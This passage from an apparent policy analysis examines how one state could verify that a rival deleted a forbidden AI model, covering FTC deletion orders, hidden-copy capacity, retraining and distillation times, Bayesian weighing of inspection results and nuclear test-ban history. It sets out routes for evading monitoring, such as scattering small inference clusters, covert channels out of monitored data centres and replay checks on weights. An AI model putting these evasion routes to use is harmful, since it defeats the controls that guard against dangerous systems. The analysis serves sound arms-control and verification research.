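The remaining source of evidence is B's engineers, who will remember what they did with the checkpoints and may talk if B lets them or if they leave the country. Interviews and defectors helped expose Iraq's programme, and former experts led inspectors to the cylinders near Aleppo. Tips from foreign governments were much less useful in Iraq. Inspectors visited many suspected biological weapons sites that other states had named, and none turned out to be part of the programme. The tips didn't include the main factory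 at Al Hakam or two other sites that Iraq later admitted using.

A should ask for interviews early, while the engineers still remember the details. It also needs B to keep the files until inspectors have checked them. The OPCW asked Syria's new government to preserve suspected sites, and the government was cooperating, but by its own account the cylinders still ended up in a scrapyard.

### When a regulator orders a company to delete a model

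Governments have also ordered companies in their own countries to delete models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has done this mostly where a company built a model with data that it shouldn't have collected or used. The main orders are:

| Company and year | What the company had done | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collected Facebook users' data through a deceptive quiz app | The data and any algorithms or other work based on it |
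| Everalbum, 2021 | Used customers' photos to develop face recognition | Certain photos and face data, and the models and algorithms built with them |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data in a weight-loss app without proper consent from parents | The data and the models or algorithms built with it |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Collected schoolchildren's data without proper consent | Models and algorithms built with that data |
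| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used face recognition on shoppers and wrongly flagged some as thieves | The images and any algorithms developed from them |

In an earlier settlement with Google and YouTube over children's data, the FTC let the companies keep the algorithms they had trained on that data, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order "an important course correction". Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains the reason for deleting the model as well as the data. A model is a product of the data it learned from, so a company that deleted only the data would keep much of the benefit.

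The FTC ordered Everalbum to delete models and algorithms that the order called "Affected Work Product." According to the law firm Mintz (2024), this covered anything developed "in whole or in part" with the data, and the company had 90 days to comply. The wording is broad enough to include later models that Everalbum had built from the first, much like the related models that B would have to list.

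Everalbum also had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had deleted the models. The report proves only that the company told the FTC this, since an engineer could have kept a copy at home without changing what the report said. Mintz nonetheless writes that it "demonstrates that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms".

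The other cases add little technical evidence. Cambridge Analytica had already filed for bankruptcy and didn't answer the FTC's complaint. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies to delete the images and algorithms they had received, so part of the deletion depended on businesses that weren't parties to the order.

The FTC used the remedy again in 2024, when it ordered Avast, which makes antivirus software, to delete algorithms derived from customers' browsing data. But the FTC can reverse its orders under a later government. In December 2025 it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it decided the order unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*. The Rytr order concerned fake reviews and didn't require the company to delete a model.

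### Switching off two models for 19 days

A US Commerce Department export-control order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two far more powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, worldwide. Nothing was deleted, and both models returned to public use on 1 July.

The episode showed how quickly a government can act against a company on its own territory. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that the government can suspend American developers' main products with little warning. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes the wider set of controls as a de facto licensing system.

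It was also easy to verify that public access had ended, because anyone with an account, in any country, could try the models and find that they didn't work. But the order left the weights with Anthropic, so the company could restore the service within weeks. An outsider with an account couldn't tell whether anyone inside the company or the US government was still running the models.

A could ask B for something similar as a first step, since it is quick and B can reverse it if the talks fail. This would be useful if B were selling access to the model, but B's secret run has no public service to switch off, so A would have nothing to test.

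### Why a sworn statement wouldn't satisfy a rival

The FTC can accept much weaker evidence than A because it has power over the company. An executive who signs a false statement can go to prison. The agency can demand documents, question employees and take the company to court, and an employee who reports a hidden copy has legal protection. Most companies would also gain too little from secretly keeping an old face recognition model to justify the risk of lying, because they couldn't use it openly. If a company sold a product based on the supposedly deleted model, customers or competitors might notice.

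Nearly all of these incentives are reversed for B. B's officials would sign the statement on behalf of the government that wants to keep the model, and B's courts would be unlikely to punish them for lying. An engineer who told A about a hidden copy could go to prison for revealing a state secret. B could also benefit from the copy without selling a product, for example by using it for military planning or keeping it in case the agreement collapsed.

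A sworn statement from B might still be useful. It would name the people responsible and commit them to a detailed account, which A could later compare with interviews and records. Iraq's changing declarations about VX helped inspectors in this way, because each new version contained specific claims they could check. But A would need the right to make such checks, because the statement's value would come from them.

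International inspectors came closest to having a regulator's powers in Iraq. Under an agreement of May 1991, UNSCOM could go anywhere in the country without notice, interview people, copy any record, take samples and fly its own aircraft overhead. Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, yet it still hid its biological weapons programme for four years. B, which has not lost a war, would probably refuse to give A anything like the same access.

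## What could a state still do after deletion?

Suppose state B has carried out the deletion and state A has seen all the evidence it will get. If B kept a hidden copy, it can run the model immediately, limited only by the chips it can use without A noticing. If B kept no copy, it has to train the model again, but it still has the data, the code and the people who trained it the first time.

### What one server can do

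An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. A one-terabyte model fits, with about 128 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. An H200 calculates at the same speed as an H100, so the server counts as eight H100-equivalents.

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues requires states to declare and monitor clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. B could therefore keep two of these servers without having to declare them or have them monitored. Even Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would fit on 12 H200s.

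The limit is this high because Scher and colleagues designed it to stop training. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where the draft starts to require approval, and two years to reach 10^24, where it bans training. They say a later revision might lower the limit to eight H100s. That wouldn't stop B, because one server would still be within the limit, and at half a byte per weight the model would fit on four chips.

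One server with eight H200s could produce about 105 million tokens a day from a one-terabyte model. To write a token, the chips have to read the weights from memory. They can read about 38 terabytes a second, so they can go through the model at most 38 times a second. Each pass can add one token to many conversations at once. If B runs 64 conversations and the server reaches half its top speed, it produces 19 × 64, or about 1,200 tokens a second, and each conversation grows by about 14 words a second. The real output could easily be a few times higher or lower, depending on the model's design and the length of the conversations.

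### When a few copies are enough

That is like having sixty-four experts who never tire, which is plenty for work where the quality of the answers matters more than the quantity. B could use the model to look for flaws in A's military software, advise a weapons laboratory or plan a negotiation.

A state would need about 950 servers, or 7,600 chips, to serve a country of 100 million people with 1,000 tokens each per day. A thousand servers would draw roughly ten megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

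B could make the servers harder to find by scattering them. Chips training a model have to exchange updates constantly, but servers handling separate conversations don't, so 500 sites with 16 chips each could do the work of one site with 8,000. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips would cost $250 million. B would also have to get them without leaving sales records, which is quite possible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. B's 8,000 chips would be about 1% of the median estimate of 660,000.

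Barnett worries most about the model being used for AI research, because a model that can do it could find better training methods just by running. Two servers would let B run 128 conversations at once. If each conversation did the work of one researcher, but for 168 hours a week instead of 40, together they would do the work of about 540 people. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world can contribute to frontier research, so 540 more would be a serious addition.

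But researchers also need chips for experiments, and B's chips would be busy running the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models how AI could speed up AI research but leaves out this bottleneck, counting only the computing that runs the automated researchers. With two hidden servers, B would probably have more ideas than it could test.

### Approving weights instead of counting copies

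A could try to control which models B's chips run, since it can't count B's copies. One rule that Cankaya wants verification to support would require states to get every AI system approved before anyone used it, even inside the company that built it. A hidden copy would then be useless in any data centre that A can monitor.

The idea is also part of Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The group, best known for its forecasts, calls the plan a recommendation and not a prediction. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by one of the contributors, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other country can audit. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare.

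To check this, A and B would agree on a list of approved models and record the hashes of their weights and code. A would then pick answers at random from the traffic that the network taps had hashed. An isolated computer would rerun the questions on the approved weights, much as it would to catch weights hidden in outgoing text.

If B had used the forbidden model, its answers wouldn't match A's reruns. Say B uses a monitored data centre to produce as much as one hidden server would, which is about 105,000 answers a day at 1,000 tokens each. If A reruns one answer in a million, B has a 90% chance of going undetected for a day, but about a 4% chance of going undetected for a month. If A reruns one in 10,000, B's chance falls below 5% within seven hours. At that rate, reruns would add 0.1% to the cost of running the data centre, even if each one cost ten times as much as the original answer.

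A covert channel of one kilobit a second is far too slow to leak the weights, but it can carry a model's answers at about 60 tokens a second, or nearly four million words a day. If B loaded the forbidden model onto a few chips inside the data centre, it could get useful answers out without sending anything through the taps. This is a good reason to combine replay with regular memory wipes, as Plan A does.

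### The chips outside the system

None of this affects chips that A doesn't know about. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. It also calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build an AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage.

The 1.5% is a lot of computing power for a state that already has a forbidden model. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If China hid 1.5% of that, it would keep 30,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run about 240,000 conversations at once. China's total would probably be much larger by the time a real agreement began.

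The decade might also be too long an estimate in B's case, because the forbidden model could do some of the secret project's research. How much time that would save depends on how good the model is at AI research, which A may not know.

Barnett concludes that containing a dangerous model would require finding and monitoring even the small clusters that can run it, which might be prohibitively difficult. A limit on the total memory of unmonitored clusters, which Barnett mentions as a defence against training spread over many sites, might help. A model has to fit in a cluster's memory to run there, so the limit would directly restrict where it could run. But a limit of, say, 400 gigabytes would also cover many ordinary servers, and A would still have to find the clusters that exceeded it.

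### Training the model again

Now suppose B really did delete every copy. The weights are the result of a long calculation, and B can repeat it.

The largest training runs have probably already passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An H100 can do 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes B gets 40% of that rate. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 29 days on 100,000 chips, or about 500 years on 16.

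Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, assuming 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, and 50% utilization. These settings give 12 days on 100,000 chips and 200 years on 16. The table shows both ends of the range and what a hidden copy could do with the same number of chips.

| H100-equivalents | Conversations a hidden copy could run at once | Time to repeat the training run | How hard the chips are to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
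|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 200 to 500 years | Challenging |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 3 to 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 4 to 10 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 800,000 | 12 to 29 days | Easy |

The first row overstates what B could do. During training, the chips have to store the optimizer state and other data as well as the weights, which usually takes more than ten terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so B would have to keep moving data to and from slower storage or train a smaller model.

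The larger danger is that B could link many small sites. A thousand sites with 16 chips each could in theory finish the run in about six months at the slower settings. The draft treaty counts chips working together over a network as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but A would have to detect it. Methods such as DiLoCo reduce the traffic between sites, and developers keep publishing better ones.

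B already knows which settings work, so in a second run it could skip the failed experiments and go straight to the final run. If its inventory left out a checkpoint from halfway through the first run, it could also skip half of the computing.

A could also demand that B delete the data and the code, but B would have just as much trouble proving that it had kept no copies of those files. The code is also small enough for a few engineers to write again. The draft treaty would restrict the engineers' research and have inspectors interview them. These measures might reveal a second training run, but the engineers would still remember how they did the first.

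### How better methods shorten the wait

B could need less than two hundred years, because that figure assumes it trains the way developers do now. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate, from 2024, that the number needed falls by two-thirds every year.

With progress that fast, B would do best to wait before starting. After *t* years the run takes 200/3^*t* years, so B finishes after

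*t* + 200/3^*t*

years in total. If B waits five years, the job shrinks by a factor of 243 and takes about ten months, so B has its model back 5.8 years after deleting it. That is about the best it can do. Starting from 500 years instead of 200 would add only ten months.

The same arithmetic limits what A can gain from stricter rules on chips. Halving the number of chips B may use doubles the time B needs for the computation, but less than eight more months of progress makes up for that. To hold B back by the same amount every year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to less than one after three.

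Estimates of how fast the computing needed falls vary widely. The newest comes from Tadepalli, who combined four earlier estimates and got 0.92 log points a year, or a factor of about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about ten, but calls the method "quite unreliable". The highest rate Barnett cites is 60.

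| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computing | Earliest finish on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low end | 1.5 times | 13 years |
| Tadepalli, central | 2.5 times | 6.8 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 5.8 years |
| Tadepalli, high end | 7.5 times | 3.5 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 times | 3.1 years |
| Barnett, highest | 60 times | 1.9 years |

Tadepalli's figure isn't an exact fit for this purpose because the most heavily weighted of its four estimates measures how fast the cost of running models has fallen, rather than the cost of training them. The other three concern training.

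All these time estimates may be too short for a small cluster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress depends on scale, so developers with huge data centres have gained more from it than smaller ones. A method that cuts the computation needed tenfold on 100,000 chips might cut it much less on 16.

The wait also depends on someone making the discoveries, so it gets longer if the agreement's ban on research works and slows progress. But progress sometimes comes in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Another discovery of that size, inside B or anywhere else, would bring B's date forward by about two years.

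### Learning from saved answers

B may not need to repeat the whole training run. Before deleting the model, it could have saved many of the model's answers to train a smaller model on later. This technique, called distillation, works even when the original model no longer exists.

The answers take up little space. A year's output from one server would be about 38 billion tokens, or roughly 150 gigabytes of text. B might already have much of this in ordinary test logs, and A's inspectors might not think to ask for it because they are looking for weights. B could also have saved the model's probabilities for each possible next word, which would teach a smaller model more than the text alone.

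Training on the answers takes little compute. Each token requires about six operations per weight, so training a model with 32 billion weights on the whole year's output would take about 7 × 10^21 operations. That is below the 10^22 operations at which the draft treaty starts to require approval. Sixteen H100s could do it in about two weeks.

Two results from January 2025 suggest how much ability B might recover. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on a hard mathematics contest for American school students rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it generate more reasoning before answering. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

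DeepSeek did something similar on a larger scale, using about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. A 32-billion-weight model trained on them got 73% in the same contest, while R1, which is about 21 times larger, got 80%. A model of the same size trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, got only 47%. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model trained on R1's examples got 62% and R1 got 72%.

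Developers clearly value saved answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A can infer from this how much effort rivals will put into getting such answers, but not how much ability they gained from them. B wouldn't need fraudulent accounts, since it owned the model.

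Still, distillation probably wouldn't give B the whole model back. The models in these experiments had already learned a great deal of mathematics, and the saved solutions may mostly have taught them to use it. If the forbidden model was far ahead of everything else, B would have no equally good starting point. The saved answers also cover only the questions B thought to ask before the deletion. A smaller model trained on those answers might do well on similar questions but badly on a problem that comes up two years later.

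### How much time deletion buys

If B kept a copy, deletion doesn't delay it. If B deleted every copy and nobody limits its computing, deletion delays it by about a month, plus however long it needs to prepare the training run. A would get some warning, because a run on 100,000 chips is hard to hide. B would also have to break the agreement a second time while A was watching for it, and the political consequences may deter B more than the lost month.

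Limits on computing make an honest deletion much more effective. If B has no site larger than 16 chips and can't link its sites, it needs about six or seven years to get the model back on the central estimates, and between two and thirteen on the others. But if it has hidden 30,000 chips and can connect them without A noticing, it needs only one to three months. The delay therefore depends mostly on how many chips A has failed to find. Even when the limits hold, B could have a weaker, distilled version within weeks.

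If A could get either deletion or limits on computing, but not both, it should usually choose the limits. They would slow retraining and keep a hidden copy from running at scale, whereas deletion would not stop a state with a big data centre from training the model again. The exception is a model so dangerous that even 64 conversations are too many, for instance because it can design a pandemic virus. A limit low enough to prevent that many would have to cover single servers in ordinary offices and universities, so A would depend almost entirely on B's honesty about its copies.

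## How would a suspicious state weigh the evidence?

B can't prove that it kept no hidden copy, so A's government must decide whether to accept the removal while some doubt remains. It can start by roughly estimating the probability that B kept a copy and working out how much each piece of evidence should change that estimate.

### From 30% to 17%

Suppose A initially thinks there is a 30% chance that B kept a hidden copy. (The inputs in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.) A's inspectors supervise the wiping of B's machines, search the buildings and find nothing wrong. If B has a hidden copy, there is an 80% chance of this clean result, because the copy is probably somewhere else. If B has none, the chance is 98%, because a fault or a lost record makes an honest B look suspicious in the other 2% of cases.

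It helps to imagine 1,000 such cases. B has a hidden copy in 300 of them, and the inspection comes out clean in 240 of those. B is honest in the other 700, and the inspection comes out clean in 686. The share of clean inspections in which B has a copy is therefore

240 / (240 + 686) = 26%

So a large and expensive inspection has lowered A's estimate by only four percentage points.

Now add a whistleblower programme, which gives B's staff a safe way to tell A about a hidden copy. Say that nobody comes forward 60% of the time if there is a copy, and that nobody ever does if there isn't. After a clean inspection and no reports, 144 of the 240 cases with a copy remain, along with all 686 honest ones:

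144 / (144 + 686) = 17%

Some of the inputs matter much more than others:

| Change to the example | A's final estimate |
|---|---|
| No change | 17% |
| An honest B always passes the inspection | 17% |
| The inspection finds 40% of hidden copies instead of 20% | 14% |
| The whistleblower programme reveals 80% of hidden copies instead of 40% | 7% |
| A starts at 10% instead of 30% | 5% |
| A starts at 60% instead of 30% | 42% |

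Doubling the whistleblower programme's success rate helps more than doubling the inspection's, because it cuts the share of missed copies by two thirds rather than a quarter. A's starting estimate matters even more, but inspectors can't supply it because it depends on B's motives and record, which in this case includes a secret training run.

To lower its suspicion from 30% to 5%, A would need checks that together catch about 88% of hidden copies, even if they never raised a false alarm. To lower it to 1%, the checks would have to catch nearly 98%.

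### When the checks fail together

The 17% estimate depends on the two checks failing independently, which they probably don't. If B gives a memory card to three trusted officers, the inspectors are unlikely to find it and the officers are unlikely to talk. In the worst case, the inspectors would miss the copy every time the staff stayed silent. That would leave 180 cases with a copy instead of 144, and A's estimate would rise to 21%.

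The problem grows with the number of checks. Suppose A ran six checks, and each missed 60% of hidden copies and never raised a false alarm. If they failed independently, all six would miss the same copy only about 5% of the time, and finding nothing would lower A's estimate from 30% to 2%. If the same precautions defeated all six, the estimate would fall only to 20%.

Baker and colleagues call their six methods "largely independent" and add that methods relying on staff can also expose attempts to defeat the technical ones, since tampering with thousands of chips takes many people. That is a good argument for the large computing projects they have in mind, but it is weaker for hidden copies of weights, because very few people are needed to hide a memory card.

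### Who would know?

Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person who knew a secret had an independent 1% chance of telling A, the chance that nobody told would be 6% with 287 people and 97% with three. For three people to give A the 40% chance of a report in the example, each would need about a 16% chance of talking, which seems high for officers B picked for their loyalty.

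Staff are therefore a good source on whether B carried out the run and what it produced, but a poor one on a copy that B hid. They might still reveal routine copies, such as a backup in another city, because more people would have handled those.

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues provides for interviews with researchers who have worked on restricted topics. The United States and China would conduct them, and the researcher's own government could have an official in the room to prevent misconduct. However, a researcher from B would be less likely to confess in front of B's official. The draft would also track where such researchers work and place auditors inside some high-risk organisations. These measures are meant to catch forbidden research, but A could also use the interviews to ask about copies of the weights.

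The protection for informants is broader and covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and their families. States may not punish them, secrecy clauses in their contracts don't apply, and other members must offer them asylum and help them travel safely. The draft doesn't include payment for informants, which Scher and colleagues think could look like bribing citizens to betray their country.

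An informant also has to reach A without B noticing. Baker and colleagues suggest that B regularly send all its relevant staff to an office that A controls. If every visit lasts equally long, B can't tell who said something. During a visit, an employee could check B's declarations against what they know and might notice, for instance, that a storage system they used to maintain is missing from the inventory.

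### Intelligence and challenge inspections

A can gather intelligence without B's permission. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each continue their own intelligence gathering, and all members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and similar monitoring. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. Satellites can't detect a file, but an intercepted message or a spy in the right ministry might reveal one. A would then have difficulty persuading anyone else, because showing the evidence could expose the source.

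A tip can also lead to a challenge inspection, in which inspectors demand access to a suspected site at short notice. Scher and colleagues modelled their version on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Once the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection, the state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both sides have to approve the inspectors, and each state can face at most 20 such inspections a year.

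This would work fairly well for a hidden data centre, which B couldn't empty in a day without anyone noticing. To find a memory card, A would have to know the right building and then search it for something the size of a fingernail. The Council's consensus rule applies here too, so B could block an inspection if it had a seat.

### Alarms that look like cheating

In the example, the inspectors find something in 60 of the 300 cases with a hidden copy and in 14 of the 700 without one. When they do, A should be 81% sure that B is cheating. About one alarm in five is false. If A had started with only a 5% suspicion, about two thirds of the alarms would be false. If each inspection of an honest state has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm, a state inspected 20 times in a year has a 33% chance of at least one.

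An alarm during a deletion might come from a drive that fails halfway through the wipe, or from one that a technician threw away without recording it. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) says that nuclear disarmament would likewise inevitably produce some discrepancies, even in states that complied faithfully. If B cheated, it could blame a malfunction, as it could after a failed replay of training. But Cankaya warns that the agreement will soon collapse if A treats every fault as cheating.

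Baker and colleagues suggest that A respond in stages. It first asks for an explanation, then investigates the suspicious area more closely, then asks for more intrusive access. In an emergency, it can demand that B switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation. A could also impose partial penalties for unresolved cases, so that B can't hide one real violation among many doubtful ones. For the first stage, the draft treaty would give B 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it.

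These stages work less well for a missing drive than for a suspicious data centre. Nuclear inspectors who find a discrepancy can measure the remaining material again, but if B says it shredded a drive last spring, there may be nothing left to examine. Switching off B's declared machines also has no effect on a copy elsewhere. Someone then has to decide what to believe. Under the main weapons treaties, according to NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, inspectors report what they found, but governments make the final judgment on whether a failure was an honest error, negligence or a deliberate act.

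### When inspection looks like espionage

More searching would improve A's odds of finding a hidden copy, but even an honest B has good reasons to limit it. Searching for a terabyte of weights means looking in places that have nothing to do with AI, such as military bases, weapons laboratories and the safes of B's intelligence service. A would learn a lot there that it could use in a war.

An honest B would therefore refuse many of the same requests as a cheating B, so A can't conclude much from a refusal. If an honest B would refuse to open its intelligence headquarters 90% of the time, and a cheating B 95% of the time, a refusal should raise A's estimate of the chance that B is cheating only from 30% to 31%.

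*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this can become a loop. B fears spying and restricts access, which leaves A with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement in A's capital use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which makes B more afraid of spying. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because the software that detects a violation can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. For example, records of when chips were available could show how reliable B's computing is. B also has to consider what A might learn from stored data years later, with better AI.

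Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that B can check exactly what A collected, kept and passed on. The wiping test already comes close, since A's inspectors never read the old contents of the memory. It is hard to imagine how B could check a search of a ministry in the same way.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union had this argument in the early 1960s, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said three inspections a year were enough and any more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

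The proposed number of inspections changed considerably. In 1960 the Americans suggested 20 a year and the Soviets three, according to a chronology in TIME. In November 1961 the Soviets withdrew their offer, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* records that William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, later thought six would be acceptable, when the official American position was ten. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven, and the Soviets were offering two or three.

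The two sides couldn't even agree on what they had offered. The Soviets believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had proposed two to four inspections in an informal conversation without an interpreter. Dean insisted that he had proposed eight to ten.

The American number was based partly on how many tremors the seismographs couldn't identify, but the science didn't dictate seven. The Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko argued that the Americans had shown their earlier quota to be baseless by cutting it in half, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. Suppose there were 70 unexplained tremors a year and one was a bomb (again, an illustrative number). Seven random inspections would find it 10% of the time and three would find it 4% of the time, and seismologists couldn't say which was enough. Daley calls both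 numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

In July 1963 the American envoy Averell Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev would no longer accept any inspections. When Harriman assured him that the Americans had no plans to spy, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat the mice but not the bacon. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, and Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as the person looked away. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the American ambassador had described Khrushchev a year earlier as "obsessed" with the idea that the United States wanted to locate his missiles.

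The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and required no inspections. It left out underground tests, the only kind they couldn't agree how to verify.

A and B could reach a similar compromise by agreeing on limits for large data centres, which A can monitor, and leaving the question of hidden copies open. Governments often accept even less verification. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice.

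A therefore can't decide what to do from the 17% alone. Suppose A could certainly stop B from using a hidden copy, but only through sanctions or sabotage that would also harm A. Acting at 17% makes sense only if a hidden copy would do A at least about six times as much harm as the action would. Ministers who accept the same evidence might still put the harm far above or far below that level. Anyone who wants to reject the deal can also always argue that B might have put a memory card in one more place.

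### Can anyone verify an agreement on AI?

Researchers disagree about how far AI verification can go, but they are mostly considering future training. Their arguments apply rather differently to a model that already exists.

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed their draft treaty to stop training before a dangerous model exists, so it does little to help A with a training run that B has already finished. They would set the limits low because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. The institute's earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is more optimistic about verification in general. Many of the ideal technical tools don't exist yet, but the report argues that physical access, such as data centre inspections, can often take their place. This works only if A knows which building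 to inspect.

Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative call themselves "cautious optimists" in *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025). They think some checks are possible today and that a system that works at scale may take a few years of intense effort. Baker and colleagues at RAND likewise think states could eventually have six working layers of verification, though they expect the technical layers to remain possible to defeat until research advances a lot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre inspections as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously.

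Most of this optimism depends on checking chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises an earlier argument by Baker that verifying AI could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements, if states concentrate on hardware. Such checks could limit how widely B used a hidden copy of its model, but they wouldn't find a copy that B was only storing.

The sceptics start from the difference between information and weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe this in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and write that AI has no comparable measurement. They want researchers to develop new methods. The contrast with missiles is even sharper for deletion, since a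 memory card in a drawer emits nothing that A could measure to learn what is on it.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go much further. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary, and say that neither weights nor hours of chip time can be inspected. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing these claims, from a conversation with one of them.) They are right about weights that B has already had a chance to copy, but they overstate the difficulty of verifying chips, which inspectors can count. They propose that the United States keep chips and chipmaking tools from its rivals, which also depends on knowing where the hardware goes. They point out that smugglers and cloud customers already often get around such controls, and an inspectorate would face the same problem.

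Daley's position lies between these. He thinks monitoring large training runs is worthwhile, but that nobody will prove that no cheating has occurred. States should instead aim, in his view, to detect serious cheating early enough to respond. If A discovers a run only after B has trained and copied the model, he writes, A has "information, not a warning". He suggests that rival states start testing monitoring methods together before they negotiate, as seismologists did for two decades before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Joint trials could also replace some of the guesses in A's calculation with measurements, such as how often inspectors find a drive deliberately hidden in a data centre.
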